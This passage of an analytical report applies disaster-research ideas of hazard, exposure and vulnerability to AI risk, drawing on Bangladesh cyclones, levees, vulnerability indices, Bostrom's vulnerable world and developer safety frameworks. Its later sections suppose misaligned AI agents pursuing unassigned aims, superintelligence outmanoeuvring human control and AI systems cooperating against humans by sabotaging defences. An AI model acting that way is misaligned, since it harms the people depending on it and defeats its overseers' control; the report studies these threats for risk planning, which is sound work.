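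Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar, on the same bay, in May 2008, six months after Sidr, with winds of more than 200 km/h. International forecasters had warned of it several days ahead, but the authorities passed on the warning poorly and had published no information about shelters. More than 140,000 people died or were presumed dead. The two storms hit different coasts, so this is not a controlled experiment either, but it fits the pattern that a forecast saves few lives unless people hear it and have somewhere to go.

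Bangladesh reduced all three factors in the risk formula. Embankments and replanted mangroves control the hazard by weakening the surge before it reaches people. Evacuation reduces exposure. Better houses and warnings that people understand reduce vulnerability. The fall in deaths is therefore good evidence for several kinds of preparation, not just for reducing vulnerability.

The record also suggests that safety does not have to wait for deep social change. In the terms of the pressure and release model, most of the lives saved came from changing unsafe conditions, while many of the root causes stayed in place. Nearly 70% of the households Paul surveyed after Sidr owned no land, and illiteracy still kept some people from understanding warnings. This gives some support to the critics who wanted modest safety measures.

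Those root causes matter more for what happens after a storm. Sidr did $2.3 billion in damage and Amphan $1.5 billion, according to a table by Khan, a disaster specialist at the UN Development Programme. Amphan killed less than 1% as many people as Sidr but did about two thirds as much damage. It affected 10 million people, according to *Lessons Learned from the Response to Cyclone Amphan* (2020), by the Office of the UN Resident Coordinator, Bangladesh. In one village where it broke the embankment, the tide flooded homes twice a day afterwards. A family there may have survived because of a shelter but lost its livelihood, which would leave it more vulnerable to the next storm under *At Risk*'s definition.

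### Death rates around the world

Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, looked for the same pattern worldwide. They took 16,412 disasters between 1980 and 2016 from a database belonging to the insurer Munich Re, covering floods, storms, cold, heatwaves and droughts. Because the database gives only the centre of each disaster, they drew a circle around it and used maps to estimate how many people lived inside and how much those people produced. Then they calculated two rates:

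mortality rate = people killed / people exposed

loss rate = economic losses / GDP exposed

They repeated this for circles with radii of 50, 100, 200 and 400 km, since a heatwave affects a much larger area than a flash flood. For river and coastal floods, they counted only people and property on the flood plain.

Between 1980–1989 and 2007–2016, the average mortality rate fell by a factor of about 6.5 and the loss rate by a factor of nearly 5. Both fell most in the early years and then levelled off. Poorer countries improved faster, but their mortality rate in 2007–2016 was still 4.4 times that of richer ones. The gap was widest, at about ninefold, for wind and coastal floods.

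Total reported deaths did not fall significantly, and economic losses rose by $2.6 billion a year. We would expect this if people had become safer while many more of them, with more property, had moved into the path of hazards.

However, calling the whole fall a decline in vulnerability is a slight overstatement. The calculation doesn't measure how strong each hazard was, so a low figure could reflect either a mild storm or a well-prepared town. It also counts a sea wall as reduced vulnerability, although the wall works by keeping the water out.

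Better record-keeping could also explain some of the fall. The number of recorded disasters grows by about 17 a year on average, and Formetta and Feyen agree that better reporting is one reason recorded losses have risen. They based their averages on the median event in each year. If researchers now record many small floods that they would once have missed, the median flood becomes less deadly even if nobody is safer. A real improvement still seems likely, since separate studies of river floods and storm surges also found one, but its exact size is uncertain.

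The median also doesn't reflect the worst disasters, which cause most of the deaths. *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones*, a review of storms from 1980 to 2009, found that two of them, Gorky and Nargis, caused more than two thirds of all cyclone deaths. A country can improve steadily in ordinary years and still have most of its deaths in a single storm.

Some hazards barely appear in the records. Drought has contributed to famines, yet Munich Re's database contains no drought with a reported death. Formetta and Feyen therefore had to leave droughts out of their mortality figures. Heat deaths are easy to miss because a death certificate may list only a heart attack, and the poorest countries probably miss the most. Most databases also omit many small local disasters and indirect losses, such as jobs lost months later.

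Hill, Gorgulu and colleagues (2025), in *One-fifth of the world's population at high risk from climate-related hazards*, combined local exposure to four kinds of event with data on how vulnerable households are. They estimate that a fifth of humanity is still at high risk, which is compatible with a long decline in death rates. In *Exploring methods capturing vulnerability dynamics in the context of flood hazard research*, a review released in January 2026, Schlumberger, Stolte and colleagues criticize most flood risk assessments for treating vulnerability as fixed. Such an assessment would have missed most of what happened in Bangladesh.

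### How a flood wall can increase losses

Under the risk formula, reducing the hazard is sure to reduce the risk only if exposure and vulnerability stay the same. Flood walls are the classic case in which they do not. Geographers call this the levee effect, after the earth banks that keep rivers off their flood plains.

Suppose a plain has 100 houses. A moderate flood, with a 10% chance each year, would do $1 million of damage, and a severe flood, with a 1% chance, would do $5 million. The average loss is:

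0.10 × $1 million + 0.01 × $5 million = $150,000 a year

The town then builds a levee that stops the moderate flood but not the severe one. At first this is an excellent bargain, because the average loss falls to $50,000 a year. But the plain now stays dry for decades, land there is cheap and flat, and people build on it. Newcomers have never seen a flood, so they may put the boiler in the basement and skip the insurance. Once there are 1,000 houses, a severe flood would do $50 million of damage:

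0.01 × $50 million = $500,000 a year

The town's average loss is now more than three times what it was before the levee. With only 200 houses, the average loss would have been $100,000, and the levee would still have been worth having on this measure. Whether a levee raises or lowers average losses depends largely on how much people build behind it, which a council can control. Even building 1,000 houses might be reasonable if living there is worth more to people than the expected damage.

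In a 2020 study, Ruknul Ferdous and three co-authors compared two urban and two rural areas along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, where people have lived with different levels of flood protection since the 1960s. Population density had grown more in the areas with better protection. In the 2017 floods, death rates were lower in the areas with less protection, perhaps because people there were more used to floods and better prepared.

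Four areas and one flood season are too little evidence to settle the question. Governments also tend to protect places that are already growing, so some of the extra people might have come anyway. That is a weaker explanation for the deaths, though, because a larger population does not by itself raise the death rate.

The levee effect is a reason to plan hazard control and vulnerability together, but a poor argument against hazard control itself. Maintenance belongs in the same plan because protection encourages people to live in exposed places, and they lose much of that protection if it is neglected. In Bangladesh, engineers began building coastal embankments in the 1960s to keep salt water off the crops, and by 2008 Paul found most of the sea-facing ones dilapidated, with parts washed away.

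### Whether vulnerability can be measured in advance

To reduce vulnerability, planners have to find it before a disaster. Governments increasingly use indices that combine census figures, such as age, poverty and car ownership, into a score for each neighbourhood. A good index should predict who will suffer most when a hazard arrives.

Rufat, Tate and colleagues (2019), in *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?*, tested four social vulnerability models on Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of New York and New Jersey in 2012. Two were the leading American indices, SoVI from the University of South Carolina and SVI from the US Centers for Disease Control. The third weighted its indicators by expert opinion, and the fourth sorted neighbourhoods into five profiles instead of giving them a score. They used federal aid data to check each model against four kinds of harm, controlling for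 flood depth. The number of census tracts ranged from roughly 600 to 1,100, depending on the kind of harm.

| Outcome | SoVI | Expert-weighted index | CDC's SVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of residents applying for aid | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
| Share of renters with damaged belongings | No clear link | As expected | Opposite |
| Share of homes damaged | As expected | As expected | Opposite |
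| Property loss relative to house values | No clear link | No clear link | Opposite |

"Opposite" means that neighbourhoods the index rated as more vulnerable suffered less. Even the relationships in the expected direction were weak. In the simplest analysis, which did not account for neighbouring tracts tending to resemble each other, an index and flood depth together explained at most 14% of the variation in any outcome. That maximum came from the CDC index's result for renters, which was in the opposite direction.

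All four outcomes differed between the five profiles, and Rufat and colleagues judged this model the best. But the method was Rufat's own, and its test was easier to pass, because groups can differ without the supposedly vulnerable ones having the worst outcomes.

A vulnerability index can go wrong when an apparent sign of hardship also applies to people who are well off. SoVI's component for people who rent and have no car mostly picked out Manhattan, where many comfortable people rent and take the subway.

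Flanagan, Hallisey and colleagues (2019), who designed the CDC index, object in *On the Validity of Validation* that federal aid claims are a poor measure of suffering, because the people who most need help may be least able to deal with the paperwork. They add that expensive houses tend to stand on the seafront, where Sandy struck first. Controlling for flood depth should have corrected for part of this, but they also found 201 New York tracts that the data listed as dry although the federal flood map showed water there. These objections are serious, but Flanagan and colleagues accept that their index did not pick out the most vulnerable people in this case, and say that local officials should combine it with what they know about the area.

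They reply that no single outcome represents social vulnerability, which is reasonable, since losing a house and losing a job are different harms. But if defenders of an index can always point to some other outcome when it fails, no disaster can count as evidence against it, so someone has to say beforehand what the score is supposed to predict.

Vulnerability measures predict losses better when they are specific to a hazard. Knowing that a house is on stilts, for example, helps a planner assess its risk from floods much more than from heat. In *Using Disaster Outcomes to Validate Components of Social Vulnerability to Floods*, Tellman, Schank and colleagues found that social vulnerability influences flood deaths and damage in the United States. Models for a specific hazard and outcome predicted losses from inland floods better than general indices such as SoVI.

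### Hazards without a track record

That result is encouraging for people who face a recurring hazard, because researchers can learn from past losses which conditions matter. Planners preparing for a hazard that has never happened have no such losses to study, so they have to rely on the general indices that performed poorly after Sandy.

Most of the successes above also came from experience with earlier disasters. Bangladesh built shelters after the cyclones of 1960 and 1961, and added more after those of 1970, 1991 and 2007. Chile had been through its 1960 earthquake. Haiti had similar reasons to fear an earthquake but no living memory of one. It was also much poorer than Chile, so nobody can say how much of its unpreparedness came from inexperience.

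The European heatwave of summer 2003 suggests that money is not a full substitute for experience. It killed 68,312 people in some of the world's richest and best-organised countries, according to the records Formetta and Feyen used. They found no clear relationship between a country's wealth and its death rate across all the heatwaves in their data. Poor countries' failure to count heat deaths may explain much of this, but it cannot explain why so many Europeans died.

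Some preparations work for more than one hazard. When Cyclone Amphan approached Bangladesh in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, aid agencies had already adapted their disaster plans for the pandemic, and the evacuation still moved more than two million people. But the pandemic was a complication. The main hazard was a cyclone, and the volunteers had been preparing for cyclones since 1972.

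## Whether the idea of vulnerability carries over to AI

AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale of a great cyclone, so people preparing for an AI disaster that large have no earlier ones to learn from. They can borrow the risk formula from disaster research, but findings about floods may not hold for AI.

Many researchers have borrowed the word "vulnerability" but apply it to AI systems instead of people. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment* (2023), a survey of methods for assessing AI risk, defines it as whatever makes an AI system susceptible to a hazard. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), which offers a standard vocabulary for AI risks, also gives an AI system as its example of something vulnerable. This usage covers an email assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a web page, but not the person whose emails it forwards. *Foundations for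 Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) is closer to disaster research. It adapts a model from the UN's climate panel and lists ethnicity, education and economic conditions as things that can make people vulnerable to AI.

Specialists in disaster management don't always carry the idea of vulnerability over to AI either. In *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters*, Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao (2025) mention the view that disasters are social in origin, then sort them by cause into natural, human-caused, technological and AI-caused. They classify the Uber crash as AI-caused, which leaves out the distracted operator and the disabled brake.

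### Boring apocalypses

The most direct attempt to apply the idea to the largest risks, including AI, came from Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. They wrote for people who study existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined this as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Much of the research looked for single events that could do this, such as a nuclear war or a misaligned superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any person). Liu and colleagues thought this too narrow, and split the risk into three factors:

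existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

They call a hazard "what kills us" and a vulnerability "how we die", and exposure is where the two meet. They apply the word "vulnerability" to social, political, economic and legal systems, whereas *At Risk* applies it only to people. Like Wisner and colleagues, they warn that the formula is not a valid equation.

A huge hazard would be enough to destroy a civilisation, they argue, but may not be necessary. Histories of past collapses suggest that many were slow and undramatic, with small shocks bringing down societies that were already fragile. Preventing the spectacular hazards one by one may therefore leave the overall risk high. Preventing a nuclear war would do little for humanity's long-term survival if social strife or ecosystem collapse destroyed it a few decades later. A neat technical fix could even do harm if politicians adopted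 it as a symbolic gesture and put off harder reforms.

Liu and colleagues then divide vulnerability into four kinds, according to how people contribute to it. The table adds an AI example to each.

| Kind | Where it comes from | Example from Liu and colleagues | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Simply existing as humans | People need a constant supply of food, water and air | People cannot follow machines that act in milliseconds |
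| Passive | Failing to act | No defence against asteroids | A hospital has no plan for a week without its AI tools |
| Active | Acting carelessly | Security flaws in computer chips that almost everyone uses | Most hospitals buy the same AI model, so they fail together |
| Intentional | Keeping a weakness on purpose | An intelligence agency keeps quiet about a flaw in infrastructure software | An AI agent finds that flaw and uses it |

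The scheme divides the passive and active kinds into built, institutional and cultural vulnerabilities. For example, a public that treats every warning about AI as a *Terminator* plot has a passive cultural vulnerability. The scheme is meant to show where law and policy can help. Although no law can remove people's need for air, a government can require its intelligence agencies to report software flaws.

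The claim about overall risk is partly arithmetic. If ten separate dangers contribute equally to the risk, eliminating one leaves 90% of it. The same is true of eliminating one vulnerability out of ten, so the arithmetic is a reason to look at everything that contributes to the risk, but not to prefer vulnerability.

Liu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that work on hazards can make people more vulnerable. In their examples, AI surveillance could catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or weaken deterrence by revealing where nuclear submarines are hiding. These examples are plausible, and the levee effect is a real case of the same kind. But the article is conceptual and gives no evidence on how often this happens. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite effect, where attempts to reduce a vulnerability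 create new risks.

The framework has at least led to a useful finding about volcanoes. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN disaster office, describes a 2021 study by Mani and others that looked for places where an eruption would hit shipping lanes, submarine cables and other systems the whole world relies on. Near such a place, an eruption much smaller than the largest could have global effects. Someone who ranked volcanoes only by eruption size would have missed this. By analogy, an ordinary failure in an AI service that everybody uses could do more harm than a dramatic one in a laboratory.

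### Misaligned AI as a vulnerability

Liu and colleagues classify "misaligned, 'apocalyptic' AI" under intentional vulnerability. The other entries in that category are nuclear forces set to launch on warning of an attack, software flaws that spies keep secret, and people who want to end the world.

Misaligned AI is a strange example of a vulnerability that someone maintains on purpose, because developers by definition don't want misalignment, and it is hard to see who else would keep a system misaligned. A misaligned AI also looks much more like a hazard (what kills us) than a vulnerability (how we die). Elsewhere in the article, AI appears among the exposures that society creates while trying to do something else, and among the new technologies that pose existential hazards, so it is listed under all three factors.

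A more generous reading is that developers know the danger and carry on anyway, much as a nuclear power accepts some chance of an accidental war to keep its missiles ready. This resembles Krueger's point that a known side effect is not an accident. On this reading, though, the vulnerability is society's willingness to let developers carry on, and the AI system is still the hazard.

Calling misaligned AI a vulnerability would change the effect of the advice to look beyond hazards. Alignment research would then count as reducing vulnerability, so someone could follow the advice and keep doing exactly the research that Liu and colleagues think has dominated the field.

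Analysts can keep hazard and vulnerability distinct if they first decide whom or what they want to protect. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to allocate beds. For someone protecting the patients, a failing agent is the hazard, and a shortage of staff who can allocate beds without it is a vulnerability. For a security engineer protecting the agent, hackers are the hazard and the agent's gullibility is the vulnerability. Both analyses are sound, but mixing them up would treat the agent as both the hazard and the thing to be protected. Disaster researchers can argue that hazard and vulnerability are in some senses inseparable without making this mistake, because they are clear about wanting to protect people.

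Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) were early to apply the same formula to AI safety, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. In their example, a driver can reduce the hazard by slowing down, exposure by taking safer roads, and vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt. They then match each factor to a kind of research. Alignment reduces the hazards that a model itself poses, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness (making systems withstand attacks and unusual situations) reduces vulnerability. A further area, systemic safety, addresses all three.

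Much of this research is about the AI system rather than the people around it. A self-driving car that handles unusual situations well is less of a hazard to pedestrians, but they are as easily injured as before. An engineer could reasonably count robustness as reduced vulnerability, but that wouldn't satisfy a disaster researcher.

### What the formula leaves open

Suppose a hospital faces one AI-related hazard. There is a 20% chance each year that the hazard occurs, a 50% chance that it then reaches the hospital, and a 40% chance that it stops emergency care if it does. The chance of a stoppage is:

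0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04

Halving any of the three figures cuts the risk from 4% to 2%, so the formula gives no reason to start with vulnerability. Any reason to do so has to come from cost, feasibility or the breadth of the protection.

Cost is the simplest consideration. If spare devices and paper forms would halve the last figure for a tenth of what it would cost to halve the first, the hospital should buy the devices. Feasibility depends on who would make the change, because a hospital cannot retrain somebody else's model and an AI company cannot hire a hospital's night staff. Institutions also matter, and Sundaram and Mani note that international bodies mostly govern catastrophic hazards one at a time, while responsibility for the underlying vulnerabilities is much less clear. This could mean that some cheap improvements are still available, or that nobody is in a position to make them.

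The best argument for considering vulnerability is probably that reducing it can protect against several hazards at once. Suppose the hospital faces three hazards, each expected to cause 0.04 stoppages a year: an extortion gang, a faulty update and an AI agent with an aim nobody gave it. The expected total is 0.12 stoppages a year. Halving one hazard reduces this to 0.10, while halving the hospital's vulnerability to all three reduces it to 0.06. The larger reduction is possible only if the same preparation helps in all three cases, as spare devices might.

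However, controlling a hazard can protect many places at once. A developer who makes a model harder to misuse protects every hospital that the model could have helped someone attack. Reducing vulnerability, for example by buying spare devices, protects only one hospital, but against many hazards. Neither approach is always better, and the balance between them may be different for AI than for floods.

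### AI hazards have makers

Disaster researchers argued for focusing on vulnerability partly because people couldn't do much about the hazard. Scientists can estimate how likely an earthquake is but cannot say when it will strike, so risk managers have concentrated on vulnerability and resilience, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010).

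AI differs from natural hazards such as earthquakes because particular companies make the systems. They can test a model, restrict who uses it or decide not to release it. For hazards that a few developers can stop, an approach that considered only the victims would miss the most effective remedy and hold those developers less responsible than they should be.

The reply is that control at the source may not last. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered in the 1930s how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing related work, but he would have persuaded few of them without giving a reason, and explaining the reason would have spread the secret. Even if everyone had kept quiet, somebody else would eventually have made the same discovery. Likewise, an AI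 company cannot recall a model after publishing it for anyone to download, and keeping the model private does not stop a less careful rival from building a similar one.

Bostrom still thinks we should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, since even a short delay can help. This suggests that the two approaches are more complementary than they look, because a delay helps most if people use it to prepare.

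Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, puts more weight on preparation. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) answers a scenario in which companies build superhuman AI by 2027 and humanity reaches either utopia or annihilation by 2030. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, highlights Buterin's view that defence should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves".

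In the same discussion Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, doubts that defences will arrive in time. He asks why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody built an AI that can talk people out of delusions before other AI systems encouraged them, and where such an AI is now. He adds that even COVID-19 did not lead to massive investment in fast defences. This is a fair warning against assuming that the vulnerable will be protected. But Yudkowsky also points out that governments did not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, so the COVID-19 example counts against relying on hazard control too.

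### Attackers look for the weak point

An earthquake is no more likely to strike a town because its buildings are weak, but a criminal may choose the hospital with the worst security. A capable AI system with an unwanted aim could choose its targets the same way. The hazard then depends on the vulnerability, so the formula can no longer simply multiply the two.

US officials assessed the risk of terrorism by multiplying three figures: threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the harm if it does). The National Research Council objected that terrorists look for places where vulnerability and consequence are both high, so the threat changes whenever officials protect something. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, had already warned that such methods could misdirect spending. The council found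 the government's risk assessment methods adequate only for natural disasters.

A simple illustration shows how much searching matters. Suppose an organisation has many possible weak points, each is open with the same probability p, and whether one is open says nothing about the others. An attacker who tries n of them finds at least one open with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that each weak point is open | Attacker tries 5 | Attacker tries 100 |
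|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 23% | 99.4% |

Halving the number of open weak points almost halves the chance of a break-in by someone who gives up after five tries, but barely reduces it for someone who tries 100 times. To reduce the second attacker's chances to 41%, the organisation would have to cut p to about 0.5%, a twentyfold improvement. AI makes this worse because an agent can keep trying long after a person would have got bored.

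The assumption of independence is unrealistic, though. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) warns that institutions often use models trained on similar data, so the models may fail together. In the extreme case, all the weak points are open or all are closed, so an attacker who fails once will fail all 100 times. Halving vulnerability from 10% to 5% then halves the chance of a break-in again, but an attacker who does get in can get in everywhere. Most organisations are somewhere between this case and full independence.

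A better reply to the objection is that vulnerability also depends on how well people cope and recover, and the illustration counts only the ways in. Suppose a break-in is nearly certain and would stop emergency care for two days. A hospital that can restore care in one day halves the harm, however many weak points the attacker tried. Preparing to carry on after a break-in therefore matters more when the attacker is persistent, even though closing a few more gaps matters less.

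Attackers may also respond by moving to a hospital that copes less well, which makes the first hospital safer but not necessarily the country. Brown and Cox (2011) give an example of planning for this in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. A terrorist can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can either protect heavily against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or protect partly against both, cutting the toll of either to 200,000.

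Plan B looks like the obvious one to guard against. But suppose the terrorist can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and then the terrorist uses it. Otherwise the terrorist turns to A, which still succeeds only 30% of the time. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

- protecting only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- protecting against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

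Spreading the protection saves 36,000 more lives on average. If the terrorist could learn little in advance and was sure to choose B, guarding heavily against B would be better. The right way to reduce vulnerability therefore depends on what the attacker can find out, and AI may make that information much easier to get.

Protection can still be worthwhile when attackers can switch targets, because some will give up if enough targets are hard to attack. The National Research Council points out that an analysis exaggerates the benefits of a defence if it ignores switching and understates them if it ignores deterrence.

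None of this applies to a faulty update, which isn't aimed at the least prepared hospital. Someone who starts from vulnerability therefore still has to ask whether anyone or anything is choosing the hazard's targets. The distinction between accidents and the other two categories gives a rough answer.

### AI changes the society it may harm

AI changes how people work long before anything goes wrong, whereas a flood doesn't change a town's daily habits until it arrives. Hendrycks and Mazeika worry about "enfeeblement", in which people hand over so many important tasks to machines that they forget how to do them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* warns that building AI into government, finance and law enforcement can create structural vulnerabilities.

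Making an AI tool more reliable can increase the risk from its failures if users come to rely on it more, as in the levee effect. Suppose a tool fails on 1% of days and a hospital relies on it for 10% of its emergency decisions. Failures then affect an average of 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1% of those decisions. If the developer halves the failure rate and the hospital responds by relying on the tool for 60% of decisions, failures affect 0.005 × 0.60 = 0.3% of them, three times the original share.

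Using the tool may still be worthwhile. If it makes better decisions than tired doctors on the days when it works, patients could be safer overall. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about New Orleans, where people returned after Hurricane Katrina although the city was still unsafe, because communities have reasons other than safety for living where they do.

Harm could also build up without any single dramatic failure. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative version, disturbances spread through connected systems such as markets and politics, reinforce one another and eventually push society past a threshold. It would be hard to separate hazard from vulnerability in such a process. Arnscheidt and colleagues' 2025 framework, which Sundaram and Mani describe,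 treats both as largely products of the same global system.

This is partly consistent with disaster research. Disaster researchers already hold that society helps to produce many hazards, and Bangladesh's record shows how much vulnerability can change in a few decades. With AI, vulnerability could change faster, and the same product can be both the possible hazard and the reason people have become dependent. An assessment of a hospital's vulnerability may be out of date after two years.

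On balance, this difference strengthens the case for considering vulnerability, because growing dependence is visible before any failure. A hospital can find out now which wards could work for a day without their AI tools, even if nobody knows what will break the tools or when. Someone who looked only at the tools' failure rate would see it fall every year and miss the growing dependence.

### Hazards too large to prepare for

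Liu and colleagues concede that some hazards are so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. Their examples are a physics experiment that makes our part of space uninhabitable and the end of a computer simulation we might be living in. Nobody can prepare for either, so the only useful measure is to stop the hazard itself.

They don't include superintelligence among these examples, but it could easily belong there, since they describe it as a system that could outmanoeuvre every human attempt to persuade, control or coerce it. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest a version of the formula that divides risk by people's ability to cope. They add that this ability may be zero once people have lost control of a strong AI system, which would make the risk limitless. This isn't a literal calculation, since they use the multiplication sign only to mean that the factors interact, but it clearly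 expresses the objection that preparation is useless if everyone would die regardless.

Buterin and others who favour defence can answer that an AI system would not start with that much power. It would first have to obtain computers, money, access to laboratories or human helpers, and society can make each of these harder to get. A company that checks who is renting its computers may stop a system that nobody could stop a year later. On this view, vulnerability matters most early on, while the hazard is still manageable.

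The weakness of this reply is that people would probably rely on AI to build the defences. If the best systems were cooperating against humans, they could build the defences badly or not at all. A superintelligence might also find a route that nobody had thought to block, as in the example of the attacker with 100 tries. The reply is fairly convincing if AI improves gradually and many independent systems keep one another in check, but much less convincing if one group of systems becomes far more capable than the rest.

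How much this matters depends on how much of the danger comes from overwhelming hazards. Suppose preparation does nothing against them but halves the harm from everything else. Preparation then reduces total expected harm by 45% if overwhelming hazards account for 10% of it, but by only 5% if they account for 90%. People who disagree about that share could disagree about whether to start with vulnerability, even if they agree about every earthquake and cyclone on record. Disaster records can't show what the share is, because they contain no examples of overwhelming hazards.

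### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's "vulnerable world", which also comes up in debates about AI, uses "vulnerable" in a different sense. He means a world in which some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless society is organised very differently. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that global output falls by more than half for over a decade. He attributes the danger partly to three features of the present world: states cannot reliably stop every determined individual, countries cannot reliably cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

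| Type | What makes the world vulnerable | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make at home |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to reply |
| Type 2b | Many people each have an incentive to do a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real thing |
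| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody foresees | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

The two versions of Type 2 resemble structural risk, since replacing one government or one driver would not help much.

Disaster researchers use vulnerability to explain why the same earthquake kills one family and spares another. Bostrom applies the term to a level of technology, so both families live in the same vulnerable world, and his concept can't be used to tell which of them would be worse off.

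The remedies differ too. Bostrom thinks that protecting the world from such technologies in general would require much stronger policing and global governance. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while AI looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts officers. Disaster researchers would call this hazard control, because it stops the attacker but leaves everyone else as easy to harm as before. The phrase "reduce our vulnerability" could therefore mean building shelters or putting everyone under surveillance.

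Bostrom does not claim to have shown that we live in such a world, and he sets aside the arguments against surveillance without calling them weak. He also says that a period of vulnerability can end when people find an affordable way to keep the damage to an acceptable level, a solution that disaster researchers would prefer.

His figures are a useful corrective for anyone who concludes from the weak-point illustration that hazard control must be the better investment. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. The reason is that nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be. Suppose it would let one person kill anywhere between a million and ten billion people, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of would-be destroyers helps only if the old number was just enough to devastate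 civilisation and half of it is not. That band is a factor of two wide, or about 0.3 of a tenfold step, and there are four steps:

0.3 / 4 ≈ 8%

If one person could cause a catastrophe alone, removing 99% of the people willing to do so would achieve little as long as one remained. That is why the police Bostrom imagines watch everyone.

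## Whether the three categories distort priorities

One objection to sorting AI risks into misuse, accident and misalignment is that it discourages people from comparing measures against one cause of harm with measures that protect people whatever the cause. A city that can afford either more police or more hospital generators, for example, has to make that comparison to choose well. But people assign money, tests and legal responsibility by category, and these three categories sort harms by cause. Measures like the generators fit none of them, so they get too little support. The next dollar would therefore do more good there than on another safeguard for a model.

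Sorting risks into three categories could lead a hospital group to reject a worthwhile purchase. Suppose spare computers and paper records cost $1 million a year. They would prevent an average of $600,000 in losses from attacks, $400,000 from faulty updates and $200,000 from misaligned agents. The total saving is $1.2 million, so the group should buy them. But if a security team, an IT team and an AI safety team each compare the full price with only the losses they are responsible for, all three will turn the purchase down.

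The categories distort priorities only if people budget for each one separately, since a joint budget would solve the problem without changing the categories. The International AI Safety Report offers a small sign of separate treatment. Bengio and colleagues list offline backups as a remedy for AI-enabled cyberattacks, although a hospital could use them just as well after a faulty update. But they also list measures that help with many risks, such as keeping people able to take over when AI systems fail, "whether from attacks, errors, or unexpected behaviour". Those three causes roughly match the three categories.

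### What safety frameworks track

Categories influence what developers work on. In the DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment, leaving mistakes to standard safety engineering and structural risks to a broader response from society. This division is sensible for a developer, but it leaves problems such as a hospital's dependence on AI for others to address.

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a model needs as it becomes more capable. Anthropic (2026) describes its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version defined levels of capability and the precautions each required. Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the precautions in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible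 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, also provides for risk reports and external review.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and models that could undermine human control.

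The European Union has a voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

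These lists affect policy. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the EU code may indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide.

But the lists do not simply follow the three categories. If an AI system helped cause a release of poison gas, the release would come under the same heading in the code whether a terrorist or a careless chemist was responsible. Most of the thresholds concern what a model can do, and a dangerous capability can cause harm through misuse, accident or misalignment.

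The code gives little space to the condition of the people exposed. To help developers find risks beyond the four, it lists 37 possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities of the model, 10 of its tendencies and 13 other factors. One of the 37 is the vulnerability of the social or natural environment that the model might affect. Another is the number of users, which is closer to exposure than to vulnerability. Two more use the word "vulnerability" for weaknesses in the model itself, such as how easily someone could steal it.

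Vulnerability also matters indirectly. A model that can help design a dangerous virus is less of a threat if companies that make DNA to order refuse to supply the parts. A careful developer would take that into account when deciding how much capability is too much. Still, a developer can test its own model much more easily than inspect every hospital that might depend on it, so it would be unreasonable to expect its framework to cover both in equal depth.

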